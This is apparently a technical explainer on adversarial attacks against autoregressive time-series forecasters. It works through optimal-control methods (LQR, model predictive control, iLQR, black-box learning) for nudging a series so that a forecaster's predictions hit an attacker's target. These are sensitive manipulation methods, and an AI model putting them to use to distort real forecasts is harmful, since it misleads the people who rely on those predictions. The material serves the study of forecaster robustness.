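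The example also shows that the squared term in r should have a minus sign. With a minus sign, the value function gives a cost of 0.295 for the best attack from a start of 0, which matches the total for the two nudges and two misses. With a plus sign, it would give 3.71, which can't be right because Alice's cost would be only 2 if she did nothing.

Without noise, Alice could have found the same two nudges with the method for altered records. A nudge on day 0 moves the forecast made on day 1 by 0.6 times the nudge's size, and the forecast made on day 2 by 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 times. A nudge on day 1 moves only the forecast made on day 2, by 0.6 times. With these multipliers in a matrix M, the 2016 attack's closed formula gives 1.387 and 0.762. The backward calculation also gives Alice the policy, which remains correct when noise takes the series somewhere she didn't expect.

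Planning further ahead changes the policy little in this example. P is 0.36 with one forecast left, 0.3796 with two, and 0.3798 with any larger number. An attacker with a hundred days to go can use practically the same rule every day until the last few, because half of any push to the environment fades within a day and today's nudge barely has an effect a week later. The distant future would matter more if the environment were more persistent.

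### What noise does to the attack

The noise variance, σ², appears only in the recursion for r. Since the policy does not depend on r, Alice uses the same rule whatever the variance is and does not need to know it. Noise raises her expected cost, and she cannot prevent this in advance because the noise is as likely to push the series up as down.

The nudges do change, because they depend on the state. If noise of +1 arrives with the first nudge in the example, the series is at 2.387 on day 1 instead of 1.387, and the same policy gives a second nudge of 0.37 instead of 0.76.

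In the example, reacting to the series as it unfolds lowers Alice's expected cost only slightly. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, her expected cost is 2.81 if she does nothing and 1.10 if she commits in advance to nudges of 1.387 and 0.762. Following the policy, which lets her react, reduces it to 1.03. If she could foresee all the noise, she would cancel much of it with her nudges and reduce her expected cost to 0.45. So most of the damage that noise does to her plans comes from having to act before it arrives. Reacting would help more if shocks lasted longer, since a shock that fades quickly has done most of its harm by the time she can respond.

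The best policy is the same whatever the size of the noise, but this result depends on several assumptions. The environment must be linear, the noise must be added rather than, say, multiplied by the level of the series, Alice must see the state exactly, and her costs must be quadratic. If a forecast above some threshold triggered a large payment, for example, she would want to aim further beyond the threshold when the noise was larger. The closed formula would also fail if there were a hard limit on each nudge.

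### Which forecasts does Alice care about?

On any given day Bob may forecast many later days, and he revises those forecasts as new values come in. Alice can weight each forecast separately, according to the day Bob makes it and the day it is about. Chen and Zhu describe three natural choices of weights. Alice may care about each day's forecast for the next day, as in the example so far. She may care only about the last day, T, and want every forecast of that day to match her target, as someone who will trade on a fixed date might. Or she may care about all of Bob's forecasts.

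If the attacker cares about forecasts h days ahead, $C^h$ replaces C in the first term of the recursions. If she cares about several horizons, she sums one such term for each. The rest of the derivation stays the same.

Chen and Zhu ran the LQR attack on an AR(1) series with each of these three aims. The two-nudge example is also an AR(1), and small enough to show exactly how the aim changes the attack. With a target of 1 for every forecast that counts, the best nudges are:

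| Aim | First nudge | Second nudge | Day 1's forecast of day 2 | Day 1's forecast of day 3 | Day 2's forecast of day 3 | Cost | Cost with no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomorrow | 1.387 | 0.762 | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.295 | 2 |
| Last day | 1.707 | 0.637 | 1.02 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 0.492 | 2 |
| All forecasts | 1.683 | 0.646 | 1.01 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 0.492 | 3 |

An attacker who cares about the last day has to push much harder at the start. On day 1, Bob's forecast of day 3 is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 times the current value, so a push changes that forecast by only 36% of the push's size. Even with the larger nudge, the attacker only gets the forecast to 0.61. Long-range forecasts from a stationary model settle towards the model's average, which makes them hard to move. An attacker may do better to wait until the date is close, when the latest value has more effect on the forecast.

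An attacker who cares about all the forecasts chooses almost the same nudges as one who cares only about the last day. The only extra requirement is that day 1's forecast of day 2 should be 1, and the push for the last day already brings it to 1.02. She can't meet every target, however little she minds the effort, because Bob's model fixes day 1's forecast of day 3 at 0.6 times its forecast of day 2, so the two can't both be 1. Alfeld and colleagues' attacker fell short of the target for the same reason.

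### Why a greedy attack can make things worse

In the example above, ignoring the future raised the greedy attacker's cost by about 1%. The difference was much larger in Chen and Zhu's test on an AR(3) series. Over 50 trials, the mean cost was 133.9 with no attack, 11.5 with the LQR attack and 1,492 with the greedy attack. The LQR attack cut the cost by about 91%, even with the attacker's effort included, while the greedy attack made it about 11 times as high as with no attack.

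This happens because Bob's model gives the latest value a weight of 0.41 and the value two steps before it a weight of magnitude 0.68. When the greedy attacker pushes the latest value, she gets the modest effect she planned. Two steps later, the pushed value affects the forecast again, now with the larger weight. She can correct for this only by pushing the new latest value, which has the smaller weight, so the correction has to be larger than the original push and will itself need a still larger correction.

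The numbers are easier to follow in a smaller, invented example. Suppose Bob's forecast for tomorrow is 0.4 times today's value minus 0.7 times yesterday's. The environment has no memory, so each day's value equals the nudge Alice gives it that day. There is no noise, λ is 0.05, and Alice wants five forecasts in a row to be 1.

| Day | Greedy: value | Greedy: forecast | LQR: value | LQR: forecast |
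|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.90 | 0.76 | −0.89 | −0.36 |
| 2 | 4.44 | 0.44 | −1.15 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 7.83 | 0.02 | −0.92 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 12.35 | −0.54 | −0.07 | 0.61 |
| 5 | 18.37 | −1.30 | 1.81 | 0.77 |
| Total cost | 37.7 | | 3.37 | |

If the attacker did nothing, her loss would be 5. The greedy attacker starts well, raising the forecast to 0.76 on the first day. On the second day, her first push of 1.90 lowers the forecast by 1.33, so she has to push more than twice as hard and still achieves less. By the fifth day, she has driven the series above 18, and the forecast is further from her target than if she had done nothing.

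The LQR attacker pushes in the opposite direction. If the series stays at a constant level L, Bob's forecast is 0.4L − 0.7L = −0.3L, so holding the series low keeps his forecasts high. She lowers it on the first day. The first forecast is then −0.36, worse than with no attack, so a greedy attacker would never make this move. From then on, the previous day's low value raises each forecast. On the last day she pushes the series up, because that value won't lower any later forecast.

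Control engineers call a system like this non-minimum-phase. Making its output follow a target exactly at every step requires inputs that grow without limit, even though the system is stable when left alone. In the invented case, no effect on the environment lasts more than a day, so the growth comes entirely from the forecaster's memory.

The same case shows when the greedy attack runs away. Call the weight on the latest value a and the size of the negative weight on the one before it b. The greedy attacker chooses the next value x′ to minimise (ax′ − bx − 1)² + λx′², where x is the current value, which gives

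$$x' = \frac{a(1 + bx)}{a^2 + \lambda}$$

Each value is the previous one multiplied by ab/(a² + λ), plus a constant. Here the multiplier is 0.28/0.21 = 1.33, so the values grow by at least a third every day. With no penalty on effort (λ = 0), the multiplier would be b/a = 1.75. With λ above 0.12, it would be below 1, and the values would level off instead of exploding. A large penalty on effort thus protects a greedy attacker from runaway growth by stopping her from correcting each miss fully.

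For Chen and Zhu's AR(3) system the calculation involves more terms but works the same way. The greedy attacker's next value is a weighted compromise between where the environment would take the series unaided and where the forecast would hit the target exactly:

$$x_{t+1} = \frac{\lambda\, n_t + a\,(y^\dagger - m_t)}{a^2 + \lambda}$$

Here $n_t$ is the value the environment would produce without a nudge, $m_t$ is what the older values contribute to Bob's next forecast, $y^\dagger$ is the target and a is 0.41. Both $n_t$ and $m_t$ are weighted sums of past values, so the attacked series also follows an autoregressive equation. Whether it explodes depends on the roots of that equation, as in the test for stationarity. With λ at about 0.093, the largest root is near 1.22, well outside the unit circle. Once this root dominates, the series grows by about 22% at every step and the squared costs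 grow by almost 50%, so a greedy attack can have a much higher cost than no attack.

If Alice has the right equations, the LQR attack can't have a higher expected cost than no attack, because it is the best policy open to her and doing nothing is one of the options. A greedy attacker, who judges each nudge only by its first effect, has no such guarantee.

The figure of 1,492 reflects this particular system more than greedy attacks in general. When the latest value has the largest weight in the forecast, as it does in the two-nudge example, a greedy attacker can do nearly as well as an optimal one. In Alfeld and colleagues' experiments with altered natural gas price records, the greedy attack also came close to the optimal one. The fall from 133.9 to 11.5 is better evidence of what the LQR attack can do, though it comes from a simulated series whose equations the attacker knew exactly and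 whose values she could change with no fixed limit, only a penalty for larger changes.

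## How far can limited nudges move a forecast?

An attacker who can nudge the series by any amount can give it whatever recent history she likes, so only limits on her nudges, such as their cost, size or direction, or the time she has, protect the forecast. The same limit can make one series almost impossible to move but leave another easy to steer, depending mainly on how long the effect of a nudge lasts.

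### What an unlimited attacker can reach

Alice can set the newest value of the series with a nudge equal to the difference between the value she wants and the one the environment would have produced. After p steps she has chosen all of the last p values, which are the only values an AR(p) forecaster uses.

Suppose the environment follows the same AR(2) as Bob's model, and the series has been at zero. The false report gave −0.97 and 0.83 as the last two values, which made Bob predict 1, 0 and −0.6. Alice can make those two values real. She first nudges the series by −0.97. The environment would then take it to −0.49, so she adds 1.32 to bring it to 0.83. With noise, each value misses its target by that day's noise.

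Control theorists call a system controllable if its inputs can take it from any state to any other. To test this, they put the effect of the latest input in one column of a matrix, the effect of the input before it in the next column, and so on. For Bob's AR(2), without the constant 1 in the state, this gives

$$\begin{bmatrix} B & AB \end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 0.5 \\ 0 & 1 \end{bmatrix}$$

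The system is controllable if no column of its controllability matrix is a linear combination of the others. For an AR(p), this matrix always has ones on its diagonal and zeros below it, so every autoregressive environment is controllable, whatever its weights.

In other systems, an attacker may be unable to reach some states. Lall's Stanford lecture slides, *Controllability and state transfer*, give an example in which two values swap places at each step and the same input is added to both. If the values start at zero, they stay equal whatever the input. Lall also shows that any state Alice can reach from zero can be reached in as many steps as the state has entries. Taking more steps than that doesn't let her reach new states, but it lets her reach the same ones with smaller nudges.

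### How spreading the nudges saves effort

Take an AR(1) environment with weight θ, and suppose Alice wants its value to be higher by s after n steps. A nudge made k steps before the last one has shrunk to $\theta^k$ of its size by then. If her effort is the sum of the squared nudges, the cheapest plan makes each nudge proportional to the share of it that will survive:

$$u_k = \frac{\theta^k s}{1 + \theta^2 + \dots + \theta^{2(n-1)}}, \qquad \text{total effort} = \frac{s^2}{1 + \theta^2 + \dots + \theta^{2(n-1)}}$$

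With a weight of 0.9 and ten steps, the denominator is 4.62, so the total effort is 0.216s², compared with s² for a single push at the last moment. The nudges grow from 0.084s at the start to 0.216s at the end, so the largest is about a fifth of the single push. At a weight of 0.5, early nudges fade too quickly to help much, and spreading the push over several steps reduces the total effort by only a quarter.

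Lall gives the general formula for the least effort, which control theorists call the minimum energy. To reach a state **x** from zero in n steps, it is

$$E_{\min} = \mathbf{x}^\top\left(\sum_{k=0}^{n-1} A^k B B^\top (A^\top)^k\right)^{-1}\mathbf{x}$$

In the AR(2) example, the two nudges of −0.97 and 1.32 have a total squared effort of 2.69. Alice could reduce this to 1.49 if she had five steps to reach the same two values, and to 1.37 with unlimited time. Most of the saving comes from the first few extra steps.

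These savings in effort depend on measuring effort by the square of each nudge, so that one large nudge takes more effort than several small ones. For some attackers, effort is instead proportional to the total amount they push. At a weight of 0.9, the ten spread nudges add up to 1.41s, because part of each early nudge fades before the end. A trader with a fixed stock of gas would therefore do better to wait and use s all at once, unless a daily limit prevented it.

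### Why persistent series are the easiest to move

If Alice adds 1 at every step, an AR(1) series with weight θ eventually settles 1/(1 − θ) above where it would have been. This shift is 2 when θ is 0.5 and 20 when θ is 0.95. The larger shift takes about 45 steps to get nine-tenths of the way, while the smaller one takes four.

After Alice moves the series, the change still has to reach the forecast she cares about. Bob's forecast h steps ahead moves by the change in the latest value times his own weight to the power h. If his weight is 0.6, changing the latest value by 1 moves his five-step-ahead forecast by 0.078, so moving that forecast by 1 means changing the latest value by almost 13.

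Persistence helps the attacker at both stages. The table assumes that Bob's weight equals the environment's and that Alice has ten steps.

| Weight | Eventual shift from a constant nudge of 1 | Least effort to move the value by 1 | Share of a change left in the forecast five steps ahead | Least effort to move that forecast by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.03 | 768 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.22 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
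| 0.95 | 20 | 0.15 | 0.77 | 0.25 |
| 1 | no limit | 0.10 | 1 | 0.10 |

At a weight of 0.5, an attacker with limited means practically cannot move a forecast five steps ahead. At 0.95, moving it takes about a three-thousandth of the effort. At a weight of 1 (a random walk), the minimum effort is s²/n, which the attacker can make as small as she likes by taking longer. In a stationary series, the effort never falls below (1 − θ²)s², however long she takes.

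Some forecasters in use are closer to the top of this table than the bottom. Chen and Zhu take a forecaster of quarterly growth in US gross national product from earlier work. Its weights are 0.33 and 0.13. Raising the latest quarter's growth by one percentage point would raise the forecast for the next quarter by 0.33 points, but the forecast for a year ahead by only 0.07. An attacker who wanted to change the outlook for next year would gain little by distorting one quarter.

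When a model uses more than one past value, the direction and timing of the nudges matter too. In Bob's AR(2), a constant nudge of 1 shifts the series by only 1/(1 − 0.5 + 0.6) = 0.91, because the negative weight partly cancels it. If Alice instead switches between +1 and −1 in time with the series' swings, she can move a chosen day's value by about 3.3. The long-run effect of a constant nudge can therefore badly understate how far an attacker can move an oscillating series.

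### What a hard cap does to the best attack

If none of Alice's nudges can exceed β in either direction, she can never shift an AR(1) series with a positive weight θ by more than β/(1 − θ). This limit holds regardless of how much effort she is willing to make, but it is loose when the series is persistent.

A cap on each nudge can also block a sudden attack while barely hindering a gradual one. With the same weight of 0.9, ten steps and a target shift of 1, the plan requiring the least effort ended with a nudge of 0.216. If the cap is 0.18, Alice can use the full 0.18 on the last three days and push slightly harder on the earlier ones. She still achieves the whole shift, and her total effort rises by about 1%, from 0.216 to 0.219. Only a cap below 0.154 would stop her, because even ten nudges at the cap would then fall short.

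She has to plan for the cap from the start, though. If she follows the uncapped plan and trims each nudge to 0.18 when it gets too large, she finishes at 0.95. By the time the cap affects her, she can no longer make up the difference.

This is why the linear LQR rule is no longer always optimal. Fu notes in *Linear Quadratic Control with Input Saturation* that trimming the optimal input to the cap is optimal only if the excess is small enough. A textbook chapter, *Regional Characterisation of Constrained Linear Quadratic Optimal Control*, works out when trimming is optimal for a controller steering a system to zero. With two inputs left, trimming is optimal if applying the current input untrimmed would bring the next LQR input within the cap.

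The earlier two-nudge attack on an AR(1) shows both possibilities. When Alice cared about Bob's forecasts on both days, her best nudges were 1.387 and 0.762. With a cap of 1, she should trim the first nudge to 1, and the LQR policy then gives 0.91 for the second. Trimming is optimal here because the second nudge stays below the cap.

Now suppose that only the forecast Bob makes on day 2 matters to her. Without a cap, the best nudges are 0.545 and 1.091. With a cap of 0.9, trimming gives 0.545 and 0.9, but the best pair is 0.726 and 0.9. She pushes harder on the first day to make up for the cap on the second. Her total cost is 0.192, compared with 0.199 if she trims and 1 if she does nothing, so trimming is only slightly worse than the best pair.

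When there is no noise, finding the best capped nudges from a known starting point is a quadratic program, like the one for a capped change to past records. Solving it for every possible starting value x gives a policy. For the first nudge in this example, it is

$$u_0 = \begin{cases} 0.9 & \text{if } x \le -0.73 \\ 0.726 - 0.237x & \text{if } -0.73 \le x \le 1.17 \\ 0.545 - 0.082x & \text{if } 1.17 \le x \le 12.17 \end{cases}$$

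Two more pieces cover higher starting values, from which she has to push the series down. On the third line, the cap will not affect her second nudge, and the formula is the uncapped LQR policy. On the second line, she expects to hit the cap the next day, so she reacts almost three times as strongly to the current value. The pieces meet at their ends, so a small change in the series never makes the nudge jump.

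Bemporad and colleagues (2002), in *The explicit linear quadratic regulator for constrained systems*, developed an algorithm that finds policies of this kind for linear systems with limits on their inputs and states. The policy is continuous and piecewise linear. In an AR(p), each linear piece applies in a flat-sided region of p-dimensional space. An attacker can compute and store these regions beforehand, then look up the one that contains the current state, as *Approximate Dynamic Programming for Constrained Linear Systems* (2022) describes. Or she can solve one quadratic program at each step, which avoids storing many regions.

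If the nudges are capped, the best policy depends on the size of the noise, which it doesn't without a cap. In the example, if the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the best first nudge from a start of zero rises from 0.73 to 0.84. Alice pushes harder at the start because a downward shock may leave her needing a second nudge larger than the cap allows, while after an upward shock she can simply make the second nudge smaller.

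The exact policy under noise like this is therefore curved around the points where its pieces meet. *Optimality of certainty equivalence in expected value problems for uncertain linear systems* (2014) examines when a controller can plan optimally as if the noise will be zero. Planning this way is optimal when only one step remains, but with more steps left, the paper establishes this only for some starting states. An attacker could still plan this way and replan each day, which would usually be a reasonable approximation.

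### What sets the limits outside the equations

An attacker's share of the total often limits how far she can move it. A factory that uses 2% of a region's electricity and can vary its own use by half can move the region's demand by 1%. If demand followed an AR(1) with weight 0.9 and the factory's changes carried over like any other shock, a sustained 1% push could eventually move demand by 10%.

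The second condition is easy to overlook because a weight of 0.9 means only that high values tend to follow high values, not that one causes the next. Electricity demand may be high two days running because both days are hot. Extra demand from a factory's heaters doesn't affect the weather, so it may end when the heaters are switched off. Chen and Zhu's model assumes that nudges carry over. If they don't, the multiplier falls from 10 to 1, and spreading the nudges over earlier days has no advantage.

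Bob's forecast would still move. With a weight of 0.9, he would expect nine-tenths of the extra 1% to remain the next day. That may be enough for an attacker who wants a wrong forecast, but she has to make the full change herself each time. Carryover seems more plausible when a quantity's current value affects its later values, as with the popularity of a video on a site that recommends whatever people are already watching.

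Many attackers, like the one with the botnet, can also push in only one direction. If the series is an AR(1) with a positive weight, an attacker who can only push upward can never bring it below its natural path. In the absence of noise, her best policy for holding the series near a target with as little effort as possible is to follow the usual LQR rule when it is too low and do nothing when it is too high, waiting for it to fall.

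Control theorists have also solved more general one-way problems. *Explicit Solution for Constrained Stochastic Linear-Quadratic Control with Multiplicative Noise* (2017) derives the optimal policy when the state is a single number and the inputs must all be positive or all be negative, among other constraints. Computing this policy takes two linked recursions instead of the single LQR recursion. The noise in that paper grows with the state and the input, unlike the noise in an autoregressive model. *Policy Learning for Perturbance-wise Linear Quadratic Control Problem* (2025) also gives an optimal policy that is piecewise linear for a single-number state under one-way limits.

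An attacker who can only push values up can still lower a forecast. She can push steadily until Bob takes the higher level for normal, then stop. The series falls back on its own, and his forecasts fall with it, though never below where they would have been without her. In an oscillating series, she can push a chosen day's value below that level by timing her nudges so that their after-effects are negative on that day. With upward nudges of at most 1, she can raise a day's value in Bob's AR(2) by about 2.1 or lower it by about 1.2.

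Natural noise limits how precisely Alice can hit a target, but it doesn't cancel her nudges. In a linear series, a planned sequence of nudges shifts each later value by an amount that doesn't depend on the noise. But Alice can't correct for the latest shock before Bob sees it, so even a perfectly planned attack on an AR(1) misses its target for his next forecast by his weight times that shock.

If the shocks have standard deviation σ, an AR(1) series varies around its average with a standard deviation of σ/√(1 − θ²). With unlimited time, the least effort an attacker needs to move the series by that much is σ², whatever the weight θ. So although a persistent series is easier to move by a given amount, moving it by one of its own standard deviations takes the same effort as for any other AR(1) series with the same σ.

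The individual nudges do get smaller as persistence rises. For a shift of one natural standard deviation, the largest nudge is 0.87σ at a weight of 0.5, 0.44σ at 0.9 and 0.31σ at 0.95. An attacker with enough time can therefore move a persistent series to the edge of its usual range with nudges less than half the size of an ordinary daily shock.

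## What if the system is nonlinear or its equations are unknown?

The LQR policy is exact only if the environment follows a linear equation that Alice knows. Chen and Zhu also consider an attacker who knows the equations of a nonlinear environment, and one who has to infer the equations from what she observes.

Their nonlinear example is the growth of US gross national product (GNP). In 1994 Tiao and Tsay fitted a threshold model to quarterly growth from 1947 to 1991. The model switches between four equations depending on growth in the last two quarters, because an economy coming out of a recession behaves differently from one that is expanding steadily. $x_t$ is the latest quarter's growth, and 0.01 means 1%.

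| Last two quarters | Expected growth next quarter | Standard deviation of noise |
|---|---|---|
| Previous quarter zero or negative, latest no better | −0.015 − 1.076$x_t$ | 0.0062 |
| Previous quarter zero or negative, latest better | −0.006 + 0.630$x_t$ − 0.756$x_{t-1}$ | 0.0132 |
| Previous quarter positive, latest no better | 0.006 + 0.438$x_t$ | 0.0094 |
| Previous quarter positive, latest better | 0.004 + 0.443$x_t$ | 0.0082 |

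The LQR calculation depends on the value function staying quadratic at every step. With switches like these it doesn't, and there is generally no closed formula for the best nudge. Alice could tabulate the value function on a grid of possible states, but the table grows exponentially with the number of past values. Chen and Zhu instead use an approximation that combines two standard methods from control engineering.

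### Replanning over a short window

Model predictive control replaces one long plan with many short ones. At each time step, Alice does the following:

1. She takes the current state and looks a fixed number of steps ahead, or to the end of the attack if that is nearer.
2. She finds the list of nudges with the lowest cost over that window, pretending that the noise will be zero.
3. She carries out only the first nudge on the list.
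4. She sees where the nudge and the actual noise have taken the series, discards the rest of the list and plans again.

Replanning lets her react to noise even though each plan ignores it. It also limits the harm from a poor plan, since she carries out only one step of it.

Alice has to choose how far to look ahead. Looking one step ahead gives the greedy attack. The earlier invented example, in which the greedy attack diverged, shows how much looking further ahead can help. Alice wanted five forecasts in a row to be 1, and doing nothing gave her a loss of 5.

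| Days in the window | 1 (greedy) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (full plan) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 37.7 | 6.93 | 3.72 | 3.39 | 3.37 |

With a two-day window, Alice still starts by pushing the series up and ends up worse off than if she had left it alone. With three days, she sees that a low value now will raise later forecasts, so she starts by pushing the series down. Her cost is then within about 10% of the lowest possible, and a fourth day brings it within 1%.

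A window of a few steps is therefore often enough, but it must cover the delayed effects of a nudge. An attacker who doesn't know how long those effects last can't be sure her window is long enough.

### Repeated linearisation around a trial path

Alice still has to find the best nudges inside each window, where the environment is nonlinear. Chen and Zhu use the iterative linear-quadratic regulator, or iLQR, which Li and Todorov developed in 2004 to model biological movement. A smooth curve looks almost straight close up, so Alice can treat the environment as linear as long as she stays near a path she has already worked out:

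1. She starts with a trial list of nudges, such as all zeros, and runs the true equation forward without noise to see what path they produce.
2. At each point on the path she calculates the slopes, meaning how much the next state would change if the current state or nudge changed slightly.
3. She uses these slopes in place of the fixed matrices A and B, and the LQR recursion then gives the best corrections to her nudges.
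4. She adds the corrections, runs the true equation again to get a new path, and repeats until the corrections are tiny.

Take the environment from Chen and Zhu's black-box test, here without noise:

$$x_{t+1} = \frac{2x_t}{1 + 0.8x_t^2} + u_t$$

Suppose the series starts at 0, Bob forecasts 0.6 times the latest value, and Alice only wants the forecast he makes on day 2 to be 1. Her effort has a weight of 0.1, and she can make two nudges.

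| Round | First nudge | Second nudge | Forecast on day 2 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.632 | 0.316 | 0.764 | 0.106 |
| 2 | 0.498 | 0.637 | 0.881 | 0.080 |
| 3 | 0.615 | 0.551 | 0.898 | 0.079 |
| Best possible | 0.566 | 0.599 | 0.900 | 0.078 |

The slope of the curve at 0 is 2, so in the first round Alice expects the environment to double her first nudge and the forecast to reach 0.947. Because the curve flattens, the forecast only reaches 0.764. In the second round she uses the slope at 0.632, which is 0.78, and relies more on the second nudge. By the third round her cost is about 1% above the lowest possible.

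The first nudge overshoots its best value in one direction and then the other, because each correction assumes that the new slope stays constant over the whole step. Chen and Zhu's version always applies the full correction, while many other versions shorten it if it would increase the quantity the attacker is minimizing. Even when the method converges, it may find a list of nudges that is only better than similar lists, and a different starting list could lead to an attack that makes this quantity smaller.

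This method handles thresholds less well than curves. Suppose growth was 1% in the latest quarter. If growth in the quarter before that was just above zero, the threshold model predicts about 0.84% for the next quarter, but if it was exactly zero, the model predicts 0.03%. The slopes on one side of this jump contain no information about the other side, so Alice can't learn from iLQR that a slightly different nudge would switch the economy to another equation.

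### The test on US growth

In Chen and Zhu's test, the threshold model simulates the economy. Bob uses the linear GNP forecaster described earlier, also from Tiao and Tsay, with weights of 0.33 and 0.13 and a constant of 0.0041. The attack lasts ten quarters, and Alice wants every forecast of the tenth quarter to be 0.01, or 1% growth. She plans five quarters ahead each time.

Over 50 trials, the mean cost was 6.87 × 10⁻⁴ with no attack, 3.03 × 10⁻⁴ with planning and 3.23 × 10⁻⁴ with the greedy attack. Planning therefore reduced the mean cost by 56%, compared with 53% for the greedy attack. The difference between the two attacks was small but very consistent across trials.

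In the trial Chen and Zhu show, the planner pushes harder than the greedy attacker at first. By the fifth nudge, the planner pushes less (0.059 against 0.072) and still brings the next forecast closer to the target (0.0084 against 0.0079). The greedy attacker does almost as well overall because Bob's weights are both positive and the larger one is on the latest quarter.

The test provides little evidence about how well the method handles nonlinearity, because the system is close to linear after the first quarter. Alice is pushing growth up, which mostly keeps the economy in expansion, and the two equations for expansion have almost the same slope (0.438 and 0.443).

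The nudges are also far too large for any real attacker. A nudge of 0.059 adds 5.9 percentage points to national growth in one quarter, or 4.5 to 9.5 times the standard deviation of the model's noise, depending on which equation applies. Alice needs nudges this large because their effect on the forecast fades over time. The 0.059 nudge moves Bob's forecast for five quarters ahead by only 0.0023. The test's only connection to real data is that Tiao and Tsay fitted both equations to it.

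The reported costs don't seem to match Bob's equation either. The equation as printed makes his long-range forecasts settle at 0.0041/(1 − 0.33 − 0.13) ≈ 0.0076, already within 0.0024 of the target. Nine forecasts that close would cost about 0.5 × 10⁻⁴, or roughly 0.8 × 10⁻⁴ with noise included. This is much less than the reported cost of doing nothing, and less than that of either attack.

Without the constant, Bob's forecasts would settle at zero, four times as far from the target. The same calculation then gives roughly 7.7 × 10⁻⁴ for no attack and 3.2 × 10⁻⁴ for the greedy attack, much nearer the reported figures, so the simulation may have left the constant out. If so, the comparison between the planning and greedy attacks probably still holds, but an attacker would have had far less to gain against the forecaster the paper describes.

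### How forecasts give away the forecaster's equation

So far we have assumed that Alice knows Bob's weights. If he publishes his forecasts, she may be able to infer the weights from them. Alfeld and colleagues point out that recursive forecasts are especially revealing, because Bob computes each one by applying the same equation to numbers he has already published.

In the two-day example, Alice could calculate both of Bob's weights from Tuesday's value and the forecasts of 0.4, −1 and −0.74. If his model might include a constant, she has one more unknown and needs one more forecast, which would be 0.23 for Saturday. Even if Bob rounded the first three forecasts to 0.4, −1.0 and −0.7, she would calculate weights of about 0.46 and −0.59, which are close enough for a useful attack.

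The method fails when the forecasts hardly vary. If the predictions have all settled at the long-run average, Alice gets the same equation each time. She also learns less if she sees only forecasts for later days. For an AR(1) with weight θ and no constant, the forecast two days ahead is θ² times the latest value, so weights of 0.5 and −0.5 produce the same forecasts. If the model uses more past values, the equations for such forecasts are polynomials in the weights, and Alice needs numerical methods to solve them.

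An attacker who also sees the series can recover Bob's constant and weights from next-day forecasts made on different days, without a whole sequence of forecasts made on one day. Each next-day forecast gives her one linear equation in the constant and weights, so for an AR(p) she needs p + 1 forecasts, provided the series has varied enough between them to make the equations independent.

### Attacking while still learning the equations

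The environment is harder to learn than the forecaster, because Alice sees its values only after noise has been added and it may not follow a linear equation at all. Chen and Zhu's black-box attacker fits a linear model to it anyway and keeps updating the fit. She begins by watching the series and the forecasts without interfering. Then, at every step, she does the following:

1. She takes the most recent stretch of data, called the buffer, and subtracts her own nudges from the values they affected. She then estimates by least squares how the environment's next value depends on the last few.
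2. She fits a linear model of Bob's forecasts to the forecasts she has seen in the same period.
3. She treats both fitted models as true, uses LQR to plan several steps ahead, and carries out the first nudge.
4. She adds the new value and forecast to the buffer, drops the oldest ones, and starts again.

Her linear model doesn't have to describe the environment everywhere. If she manages to keep the series in one region, the buffer gradually fills with data from that region, where a linear model may be a good approximation.

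Chen and Zhu tested this on the nonlinear environment from the iLQR example, with noise of standard deviation 0.1. Bob used an AR(1) model that they had fitted to 50 steps of the undisturbed series. Alice wanted every next-day forecast to be 2. She used three past values in her models and a buffer of 15 steps, so she had to watch for 17 of the 50 steps before she could act. She then planned five steps ahead. Chen and Zhu compared her with an attacker who knew every equation and also waited 17 steps.

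Over 100 trials, the black-box attack had an average objective value of 4.20, compared with 1.43 for the fully informed attack (lower is better for the attacker). In the trial displayed, the black-box attacker loses control of the series between about steps 20 and 25, shortly after her first manipulations. She then quickly brings the forecasts to the target and keeps them there.

The shape of the environment's curve probably explains much of that chaotic period. Without interference, the series settles near 1.12, where the curve is flat, so Alice can learn almost nothing about the next value from the current one. Most of what she records while watching is noise around a single level. Her first fitted model may be accurate near that level, but it provides little information about how the environment responds at the levels she is about to push it to. For this reason, control engineers often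 add small test inputs to a system before trying to steer it. Alice's early nudges are large and badly aimed, but they provide the same kind of information.

Bob's equation is easier for her to learn because it is linear, fixed and free of noise. If she sees his forecasts to enough decimal places, she can recover it exactly before her first nudge. Most of the extra cost comes from not knowing the environment's equations. A small part may come from the planning window, since the informed attacker looked ten steps ahead instead of five.

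Chen and Zhu don't report the cost of doing nothing, but it can be roughly estimated. While the series stays near 1.12, Bob's forecasts stay near 1.1, and each misses the target by about 0.9. The forecasts he makes while both attackers are waiting would alone add about 13 to the cost, so the reported totals most likely cover only the attack period. Over that period, doing nothing would have a cost of about 25. By this estimate, the black-box attacker reduces the cost by more than four-fifths, even with the chaotic spell included.

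She can do so largely because this test penalizes large nudges only lightly. Bob's fitted model barely reacts to the current value, since the current value barely predicts the next. A least-squares fit to 50 steps of a series that starts from 3, as this one does, would give the current value a weight of roughly −0.16. To raise his forecast from 1.1 to nearly 2, Alice would have to hold the series at around −3 or −4, which it never reaches by itself. That takes nudges roughly twenty or more times the standard deviation of the noise. With a hard limit on each nudge, she might not have been able to move the forecasts much even if she had known every equation.

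Even without the equations, this attacker sees each true value of the series before she chooses her next nudge, and she sees Bob's forecasts as he makes them. She also knows that a nudge of 1 raises the next value by exactly 1. The paper mill with the heaters would know its own electricity use, but it might see regional demand late and might never see a utility's internal forecasts. If Alice sees the values with errors, her estimates of the environment's weights will tend to be biased, and that bias will carry over into her plans. Chen and Zhu's experiments don't include delays, measurement errors or hidden forecasts.

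They also don't include a forecaster who responds to the manipulation. Several days of wild values right after a long quiet period would probably make Bob suspicious. Even if he suspected nothing, he might refit his model to the recent data, and Alice would then be attacking a model whose weights depend on her earlier changes to the data.

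## Can altered values corrupt the model when it is fitted?

So far Alice has manipulated the values Bob puts into his equation, while his weights have stayed fixed. When he refits the equation, those values become training data and can change the weights too.

### How a series becomes training data

To fit an autoregressive model, Bob turns the series into rows for a regression, each with a value to predict and the values before it. In their 2019 paper, Alfeld and colleagues show this for six values, a to f, and a model that uses two past values:

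| Value to predict | Previous value | Value before that |
|---|---|---|
| f | e | d |
| e | d | c |
| d | c | b |
| c | b | a |

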